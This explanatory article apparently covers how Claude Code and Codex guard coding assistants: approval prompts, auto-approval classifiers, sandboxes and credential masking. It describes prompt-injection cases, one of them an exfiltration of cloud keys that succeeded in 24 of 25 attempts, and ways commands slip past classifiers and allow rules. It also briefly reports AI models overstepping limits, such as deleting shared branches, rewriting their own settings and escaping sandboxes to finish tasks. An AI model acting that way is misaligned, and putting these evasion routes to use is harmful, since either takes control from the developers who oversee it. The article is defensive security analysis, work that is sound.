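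Evidence from users is more direct, though the samples are small or self-selected. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on permissions for MCP tools, includes a study with 16 participants. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little (a few reports fall under both). One such prompt asked to run a Python project's set-up file without showing its code. People mostly report incidents when something has gone wrong, so these counts don't measure how often prompts fail.

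*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, not from growing trust. If so, a vendor shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a sign that the developer wants fewer checks. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the assistant more often. Interrupting works well when a long task is drifting off course, but a single malicious command can finish before anybody reacts.

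### Allow rules in practice

Many developers avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Liu and colleagues tested other products with prompts off, but Anthropic's figures suggest that this set-up matches a sizeable share of real use.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as one that allows any command beginning with `python`. An interpreter can run a program that starts any other command, so the two kinds of rule are practically equivalent. If all these percentages refer to the same group of users, almost everyone who had written a rule had written one that allows nearly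 anything. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

The pattern extends beyond Claude Code. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command that began with `python`. They also found a configuration file with a rule that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with the checks switched off.

A narrow rule is much safer, but it still matches the text of a command rather than what the command does. Anthropic warns that a rule for running a project's tests can let a destructive argument through if the command begins with the expected words. Rules that force a prompt have the same weakness. For example, a rule that requires a prompt before any command beginning with `git push` doesn't match a push with an option between the two words.

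Better-designed rules could help people who click "Always Allow" without reading every prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which each "Always Allow" answer applied only within a specific boundary, and compared it with the ordinary version, in which the answer gave unrestricted permission for the whole tool. Participants used the option more often with the new system, but every permission they gave was narrower, which limited what a careless answer could permit.

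### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode began as a research preview for Team plans. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. The August 2026 announcement, which made auto mode the default on Pro, Max and Team plans, doesn't repeat that advice, but still tells developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

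Anthropic designed auto mode for four kinds of danger. An assistant may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, or it may misjudge what an action affects. Planted text may hijack it (prompt injection), or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. The company had examples of the first two from internal testing, so it tuned the classifier to those and not to prompt injection. In one example, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" and it deleted branches on the shared server.

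Claude Code decides about each action in up to three tiers:

1. It immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, and commands that match the developer's allow rules. When auto mode starts, it suspends rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, including those for interpreters, and restores them when the developer leaves the mode.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. The developer can review these edits in the project's version history.
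3. It sends most other actions to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.

The second tier resembles the arrangement that let Copilot rewrite its own settings in 2025. Claude Code makes an exception for a list of protected paths, and Anthropic says edits to these go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches. A repository's settings can't start a session in auto mode or with all prompts off. They also can't change the classifier's rules. Anthropic explains that a repository could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

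The classifier works in two stages. First it gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. Limiting the longer reasoning to flagged actions saves time and computation, since most actions pass the first stage.

In the design that Anthropic described in March, the classifier received only the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Claude Code removed the assistant's explanations so that the assistant couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removed tool results, which is how planted text usually gets in. If the assistant follows an instruction in a file to upload the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives the upload request without the file, and the user's messages contain no such request. However, the classifier can't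 check where a detail came from. If the assistant tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't tell whether the job's number came from a search result or the model made it up.

If a file, web page or command output resembles an injection, a separate probe adds a warning to the main model to treat the text with suspicion and keep to the user's request. The model still receives the text. To get a command past both layers, an attacker has to write text that makes the model, despite any warning, issue a command the classifier labels harmless.

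Anthropic says the classifier now also reads the same CLAUDE.md content as the main model, so that a project rule such as "never force push" applies to both. That rule makes the classifier stricter, but in a stranger's repository, the stranger wrote the file. Anthropic keeps repository settings away from the classifier because a stranger could have written those too. Outside testers should check whether text in CLAUDE.md can also make the classifier more lenient.

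When the classifier blocks an action, the assistant receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. An assistant that keeps looking for alternatives may also find a way around the block, so auto mode returns to ordinary permission prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
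|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage reduces the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a tool that blocked one routine action in twelve would lead people to turn off the checks again.

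The 17% figure is only a rough guide because it comes from just 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval for such a sample runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" hasn't asked it to overwrite the branch's history.

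None of the three sets tests whether a repository can get an assistant to run an attacker's code. The synthetic set comes closest, since an attacker often wants to send data out. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and now lists Sonnet 5 as the default.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository. Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate on ordinary work could be quite different.

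### The study of 1,053 testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

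The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
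| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About one in ten dangerous commands, 110 in all, got past both the testers and the classifier. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. The second rate is imprecise because it rests on six refusals, but it gives no reason to expect a tired developer to catch what the classifier lets through.

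There are several reasons to treat the study with caution. Anthropic paid for it and published it in the post that defended the company's new default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed, correctly, that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anybody. A developer whose own files were at stake might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and they still approved most of the commands.

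Each tester saw one planted command, and it was plainly dangerous, so a classifier that judges the text of a command should do well. The attacks on real assistants in 2025 and 2026 often used commands that looked ordinary, such as a project's set-up step, so the 89% probably doesn't carry over to them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March suggests that blocking too much doesn't explain the 89%, although it comes from different work and an earlier version.

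The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless Anthropic randomized the position of the planted command, part of the decline could reflect which testers got that far.

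Even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. The study is good evidence that an approval prompt offers little protection when people approve commands without checking them. It doesn't compare the classifier with developers who read each command and open any script it runs. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a developer who carefully approves every action.

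Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The result fits the tester study, but users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the task. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more minor problems in auto mode, its share of serious ones would be smaller.

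### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox and asks for approval only when an action needs to go outside it, for instance to reach the network or change a file there. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent answers those requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

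Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and got no review. In manual mode, the other 720 would all have interrupted the user. Instead, the reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

On synthetic tests that OpenAI built itself, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside servers. The second figure drops to 90.2% once deletion and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because they weren't serious enough. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex in this mode. An attack there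 could also have succeeded without a request to leave the sandbox, leaving the reviewer nothing to judge.

OpenAI's Auto-review receives the assistant's visible messages and relevant tool outputs as well as the user's messages, while Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the assistant's messages or tool results. Auto-review can also look things up in read-only mode, although OpenAI says it rarely does. It can therefore trace an instruction back to a file and could, in principle, open a script before approving it. But planted text can reach Auto-review too. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier the assistant's messages and tool results, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions. OpenAI hasn't published a matching comparison, so it is unclear which choice works better against planted text.

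Auto-review stops the assistant's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A developer can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again. OpenAI advises developers to keep allow rules narrow, since a rule that allows every `python` command lets all of those commands bypass the reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues don't claim that the reviewer is secure. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The company is fixing these weaknesses, but it doesn't expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees.

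### When the command looks harmless

Developers and classifiers both usually judge a command by its text. In Mozilla's 0DIN demonstration, Claude Code's classifier would have received a request to get the project running and an ordinary set-up command, but not the DNS record that held the attacker's code. The classifier also trusts the project folder by default, which makes sense for a developer's own code but extends the same trust to a stranger's repository as soon as the developer starts working in it.

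In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking request led the assistant to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. The harmful code was in a script, a chain of scripts, a build file or a compiled program. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same model with no approval step. In one task, the developer asked for a database migration, and auto mode allowed a command that also deleted three tables. On a second benchmark of 682 tasks, 275 of which involved planted instructions, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode on, compared with 19.7% with no approval step.

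These percentages don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode through the official Claude Code program, but used GLM-5.3-Flash as the assistant and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. They ran the tests without approval in a different harness. For a better comparison, they kept Claude Code and both models the same but replaced the built-in classifier with their own system, Caper. It first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then shows the approver which files changed, what secrets the command read and what connections it attempted. With Caper, the harm rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

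Wu and colleagues also tested a stricter approver that saw the whole conversation but no report of the command's effects. It reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it could not tell them from the harmful commands. With the report, Caper blocked 1% of the twins. Caper added about half a second to each allowed command, and a blocked command left the project unchanged.

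In the 0DIN case, Caper would probably have reported the script's attempt to look up a DNS record, which is unusual for a set-up step. An attacker who knew about the trial run could try to detect it or delay the harm until after it. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt in this way.

A classifier also can't stop an action that never reaches it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in April and reported that it missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because Claude Code allows edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Developers can widen the classifier's review a little with a setting, described by Anthropic, that suspends every allow rule for shell commands while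 auto mode is on. The classifier then checks nearly all shell commands, which adds a short wait each time.

Outside researchers, including the AI Now Institute in July 2026, have still managed to run attacker code under automatic approval. Willison says he would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code users, but he wants more independent confirmation first.

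## How sandboxes and narrow permissions limit the damage

Developers and classifiers have to assess a command before it runs, and both can misjudge what it will do. A sandbox doesn't depend on that assessment, because the operating system applies the same limits to a command whether it came from the developer, a README or an attacker. Claude Code and Codex both offer a sandbox, but only Codex turns it on by default.

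### How Claude Code confines a command

Anthropic explains that once the developer turns on the sandbox, Claude Code runs shell commands inside it, and any programs those commands start run there too. A setup script can't escape by calling a second script, because the second script has the same limits.

The operating system enforces these limits. On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is built into the system. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a program a restricted view of the machine. Bubblewrap also works in WSL2, the Linux environment for Windows, but on Windows itself Claude Code can only run commands without a sandbox.

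The file limits restrict writing much more than reading. A command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold cloud keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so developers have to name the ones they want to protect.

A sandboxed command also has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network space with no outside connection, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks nearly every connection. The command can reach only a proxy, a go-between program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested site against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty.

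These limits would probably have stopped Mozilla's 0DIN demonstration, in which a set-up script fetched its payload from a DNS record and then opened a reverse shell. DNS lookups normally use UDP, and UDP traffic can't leave the sandbox. The reverse shell would also have had no direct route to the attacker.

### Codex's three modes

OpenAI's *Sandbox* sets out three modes. With the usual approval policy, they work like this:

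| Mode | Files | Commands and network |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Codex can read files but must ask before it edits them. | Codex must ask before it runs commands or uses the network. |
| `workspace-write` | Commands can write to the project folder and temporary folders. | Codex runs routine commands without asking. The network is off. |
| `danger-full-access` | No limits | No limits |

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends `workspace-write` on launch for folders under version control and `read-only` for others. A freshly cloned repository is under version control, so it gets the more permissive setting, although Codex may stay in `read-only` until the developer trusts the folder.

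Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex can read files "almost anywhere" in its default mode. Both products can therefore read a cloud key in the developer's home folder by default. Codex's newer permission profiles, still in beta, can restrict this access. One example in OpenAI's *Permissions* blocks the whole disk except the project and the folders that common tools need.

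Wiesen's account of building the Windows version shows why enforcement has to come from the operating system. His first prototype set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address. Git and package installers used these settings, but any program that opened its own connection could bypass them, so Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the Windows firewall blocks network access for one of them. Installing this version requires administrator rights, which the team had hoped to avoid.

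### One hijacked command in five settings

Suppose planted text leads an assistant to run a script that reads a cloud key from the developer's home folder, sends it to the attacker's server, and adds a line to the shell's start-up file that starts the attacker's program. The table below assumes that the sandbox leaves files readable (the default in both products), that the attacker's server isn't on a list of allowed sites, and that nobody approves an exception.

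| Setting | Read the key | Send it out | Alter the start-up file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| File limits only | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Network limits only | Succeeds | Fails at first | Succeeds |
| File and network limits | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Virtual machine without credentials | Fails, because the key isn't there | Nothing to send | Changes only the virtual machine's own file |

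All five settings exist in practice. Claude Code has no limits until the developer turns on the sandbox. Codex has only file limits if a developer turns on network access in `workspace-write` mode without adding rules about which sites it can reach. An option in Claude Code removes the file limits but keeps the network limits. The standard sandboxes in both products limit both file and network access. Anthropic built a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. The virtual machine receives the folder the user has chosen, while the user's credentials stay outside it.

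If the sandbox limits only file access, the attacker gets the key immediately. Blocking the start-up file still helps, because the developer can replace a stolen key, whereas a hidden program launched from that file could steal the replacement too.

A sandbox that limits only network access mostly delays the theft of a secret key. A malicious command can still add a line to the developer's shell start-up file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox, where it can read the key and send it to the attacker. Anthropic warns that commands can use such files to widen their own access, and it doesn't let a repository's settings switch off the sandbox's limits on file access.

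With both kinds of limit, the script can read the key but can't send it anywhere. It can still print the key, which then becomes part of the prompt and goes to the company that runs the model. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox, so if a model that had already obeyed the planted text tried to put the key into a web address, the permission rules would have to stop it.

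Developers can close this gap by blocking reads of the key. In Claude Code, a read limit in the sandbox settings doesn't apply to the assistant's own file-reading tool. A permission rule that denies reading the file is the better choice because it covers both the tool and sandboxed commands.

The virtual machine protects the key only if it doesn't contain a copy. Many developers keep keys in a file in the project folder, so sharing that folder with the virtual machine shares the key too. If the machine has open network access, the script can also send out the project's code. Deleting the virtual machine removes the altered start-up file.

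### Exceptions to the limits

The assumption that nobody approves an exception is important because both products let commands leave the sandbox or reach new sites with approval. Protection then depends again on a developer or a classifier to refuse harmful commands.

In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer when a sandboxed command needs a new site. In auto mode, the assistant lists the sites a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. An approved list applies only to that command. If the developer has turned off all prompts, the proxy allows any site that isn't specifically blocked, so the sandbox does little to stop data theft unless a stricter setting is on.

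Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In the 0DIN case, the set-up script would have failed in the sandbox, and the assistant might have proposed running it again outside. In Manual mode the developer decides whether to allow the retry, and in auto mode the classifier decides. But an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. Many developers have a rule that allows every Python command, so a Python script that fails inside the sandbox could run again outside it in Manual mode without the developer being asked.

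A repository can also weaken the sandbox. Its settings can list commands to run outside the sandbox, although those commands still go through the ordinary permission checks. Claude Code ignores these entries only when certain stricter settings are in force, and it matters where the developer or administrator puts those stricter settings.

For work on unfamiliar code, Claude Code has three settings that remove most of these exceptions:

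- `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, set to false, stops retries outside the sandbox. In an administrator's settings or a launch option, it also makes Claude Code ignore a repository's attempts to loosen the sandbox (from version 2.1.285). In the developer's ordinary settings file, it only stops the retries.
- `strictAllowlist` refuses any site that isn't on the list, without asking.
- `failIfUnavailable` stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't. By default, it runs commands without a sandbox when a required package is missing.

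OpenAI restricts its own staff in a similar way. OpenAI (2026) describes a central configuration that permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, so employees can't choose full access. It allows access to expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. However, the rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, so the configuration still depends partly on judging a command by its text.

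### Fewer prompts, and 24 thefts in 25 attempts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Prompts fell because commands inside the sandbox can run without one. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or describe their work, and the figure predates auto mode becoming the default, so the reduction for a new user today is probably different.

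The 84% drop in permission prompts is a measure of convenience. The drop could also improve safety, since a developer who sees 16 prompts instead of 100 has more time to read each one. Anthropic hasn't published evidence that developers do read them more carefully.

A security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 illustrates the kind of damage these limits are meant to prevent. A researcher sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the employee ran it. The prompt contained routine set-up steps along with instructions to read the file that holds Amazon cloud keys, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

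The attacker's instructions came from the user, not from text hidden in a repository. Anthropic's defences against prompt injection compare what the assistant does with what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for the theft. According to Anthropic, a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

The 25 attempts all used one prompt, and Anthropic doesn't name the model or the permission mode. The result therefore shows that this prompt worked reliably (a sample of 25 is consistent with a true rate from about 80% to nearly 100%), but not how often employees fall for such emails or how Claude responds to other requests. It is still relevant to repositories, because a developer who tells an assistant to follow a project's set-up notes gives a stranger's instructions some of the same authority, as the developer in the 0DIN demonstration did.

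Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation, namely network controls that block the upload whatever its purpose and file limits that keep the cloud keys out of reach. Claude Code's standard sandbox provides only the network control, because it leaves the key file readable. Even then, the user is first asked to approve the new site, and an employee who had just pasted in the prompt would quite likely have said yes. A strict list of allowed sites would have blocked the upload without giving the employee that choice.

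The prompt also nearly spread further. When researchers shared it in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The researchers added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What a hijacked command can still reach

An assistant needs to read and change a project's code to be useful, so a sandbox normally allows it to do both. A hijacked command can therefore still delete uncommitted work or put a back door in the program. For a company whose main asset is its source code, the project may be the most valuable thing on the machine.

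Changes to the project can also run later, outside the sandbox. OpenAI's guidance on permission profiles warns about scripts, build steps and package hooks for this reason. For example, a command could alter a test file, which then runs with all of the developer's rights when they run the tests in their own terminal. The altered file can also run on a build server or on the computer of a colleague who downloads the change.

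Both vendors protect some files inside the project. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, the list of MCP servers, Git's hooks and configuration, and the folder that holds VS Code's tasks. Attackers used these files in several of the 2025 and 2026 cases. Codex makes its own configuration and the `.git` folder read-only. OpenAI doesn't list the VS Code folder as protected, so a command could apparently add a task there unless the developer writes a rule against it.

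Neither vendor can protect test and build files this way, because the assistant has to be able to edit them. A developer can review the changes before running anything, or run the tests inside a sandbox too. OpenAI recommends starting from a clean copy on a separate branch, which makes the assistant's changes easier to find and undo.

Data can also leave a sandbox through the sites it allows. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its proxy let that traffic through. An outside researcher put a file with hidden instructions in the user's folder, along with an access key for an Anthropic account that an attacker would control. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy didn't block the upload because it went to a permitted address.

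Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy accept only the session's token, so requests with someone else's key now fail. The company says it had thought of the list of allowed sites as a filter on destinations, but that each entry also permits everything a command can do at that site. For example, a command that can reach GitHub to download a package may also be able to upload the project there if it has a suitable account key.

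Claude Code's proxy normally doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. It relies on the site name the program provides, so a malicious program might name an allowed site and reach a different one through the same provider. Anthropic suggests that organizations worried about this run their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

The sandbox also covers only parts of the assistant. In Claude Code, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it with the developer's full permissions, as did the background Git calls in GitSpawn. Running the whole assistant in a container or virtual machine confines these programs too.

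The sandbox boundary itself can have flaws. Anthropic says that standard components such as virtual machine software have been dependable across its products, and that the failures were in parts it wrote itself, including the Cowork proxy. It has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, without any attacker involved.

### Credentials that are less useful to steal

A sandbox is easier to rely on if a hijacked command finds nothing valuable inside. The simplest measure is to block commands from reading a credential, but some commands need one to do their work. Claude Code has a feature called masking for these cases:

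1. The developer marks a credential, such as a GitHub token, and names the sites that may receive it.
2. Sandboxed commands see a meaningless placeholder in its place.
3. When a command sends the placeholder to one of those sites, the proxy replaces it with the real token.
4. If the command sends the placeholder to any other site, the proxy doesn't add the real token.

An attacker who steals the placeholder credential can't use it elsewhere. But while the session lasts, a hijacked command can still do anything on GitHub that the real token permits, so the developer should also limit that token to the repositories and actions the task needs.

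Masking has drawbacks. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to insert the token, which requires an experimental setting. On macOS, Claude Code can mask tokens in environment variables, but it blocks credential files completely, which breaks tools that depend on them. On Linux, Claude Code can by default leave the real file readable if a developer incorrectly describes the secret's position in it.

Claude Code on the web keeps Git credentials outside the sandbox. Git inside the sandbox has only a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy. Before attaching the real GitHub token, the proxy checks, among other things, that the assistant is pushing to the branch chosen for the session. A hijacked assistant could push bad code to that branch, but it couldn't take the token or overwrite the main branch.

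Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during a set-up phase that installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the assistant starts. This protects the secrets from planted text that the assistant reads later. It wouldn't protect them from a malicious package that runs its code during installation, when both the secrets and the network are available.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage if they are stolen. In Claude Code's Remote Control sessions, a developer uses a web page to direct an assistant on their own machine. Anthropic says the connection uses several credentials, each with one purpose and its own expiry. Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine a single-session token that can be revoked without cutting off the user.

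Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx theft still worked more than a day later. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, but an attacker could still have used them within minutes, so restricting a token's permissions matters as much as shortening its lifetime.

### Set-up and broken tasks

The basic sandbox takes little effort to set up on a Mac because Seatbelt is built in. On Linux, Claude Code needs two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also require a change to the system's security settings. Anthropic rates wrapping the whole assistant in a sandbox as low effort and using a development container (a packaged working environment) as medium effort. The slowdown is minimal, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*.

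The larger cost is that ordinary tools stop working. These are some of the problems Anthropic lists for Claude Code:

- Docker, which runs programs in containers, doesn't work in the sandbox.
- Most database programs can't connect, even to an allowed site, because they ignore the proxy.
- On macOS, Git can't use SSH, a common way to connect to code hosting.
- Commands on Linux can't directly reach a database or test server that is already running on the same machine.
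- Git may fail to merge changes that affect a protected file.

Anthropic's usual remedy is to let the affected tool run outside the sandbox with full access. It warns that if such a tool acts on a project file, the assistant can edit that file and then have the tool run it without limits. A project that needs Docker for its tests may therefore give an attacker a way out of the sandbox.

At the software firm makandra, tests run by Claude Code needed sockets, channels through which programs on one machine exchange data. The sandbox had no way to allow only some sockets, so Emanuel (2026), in *Claude Code Sandbox*, recommends allowing all of them. He considers the risk acceptable because Claude Code otherwise can't run the tests or has to leave the sandbox more often. That is reasonable for a company's own code, but the same setting could be dangerous with a stranger's repository, because Anthropic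 warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the whole machine.

A full virtual machine isolates the assistant more but causes other problems. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the assistant entirely inside one, so users couldn't ask Claude for help if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the assistant's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, because they were hard to maintain in the virtual machine and some had to work with programs on the user's computer. Security teams complained that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets them export event logs but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

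A container doesn't necessarily protect the credentials inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal everything inside, including Codex's own login. It therefore recommends this setup only for trusted repositories, but a developer who builds a container will quite likely want it for untrusted ones.

### Whether limits make the risk acceptable

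The AI Now Institute advises against using any agent that takes in untrusted data and can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, including the computer it runs on. It extends this advice to agents whose answers inform security decisions. The advice applies to nearly any coding assistant that opens a stranger's repository and has a shell.

Like David C of the NCSC, AI Now says the risk arises because the models can't separate data from instructions. It expects organizations to "struggle to fully resolve" the problem even if they restrict an agent's autonomy. It doesn't think human oversight is enough either, because people under time pressure approve actions without checking them.

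Anthropic agrees with much of this. It says protection in the model will never be completely effective, and its own data show that people approve nearly everything. But it argues that people give up more and more by not using capable agents, and that the risk of using them is worth taking if firm limits cap the damage. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

AI Now's argument about models is strong, but it doesn't show that limits outside the model must fail. A virtual machine without credentials limits the damage even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. If planted text takes over an assistant there, the attacker gets the project's code and a temporary computer, which is very little if the project is open source. AI Now's brief doesn't explain why a developer should avoid this arrangement. Its main concern is national security and critical infrastructure,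 where even a small remaining risk may be too much. That standard seems too strict for ordinary software development.

Anthropic's argument applies only to products that have these limits. Claude Code starts in auto mode with its sandbox off. Anthropic describes the auto mode classifier as one layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one", but a developer who installs Claude Code and changes nothing gets only the classifier. For that developer, AI Now's advice about untrusted repositories is sound. Codex's defaults fit Anthropic's argument better, although they leave credentials readable.

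A sandbox does less to address AI Now's warning about relying on an agent's answers. In its demonstration, the developer asked the assistant to check a library for security problems. A virtual machine could have kept the attacker's code away from the developer's files, but the hijacked assistant could still have reported that the library was safe. A developer who believed the report and installed the library on their own machine would have run the malicious code outside the virtual machine.
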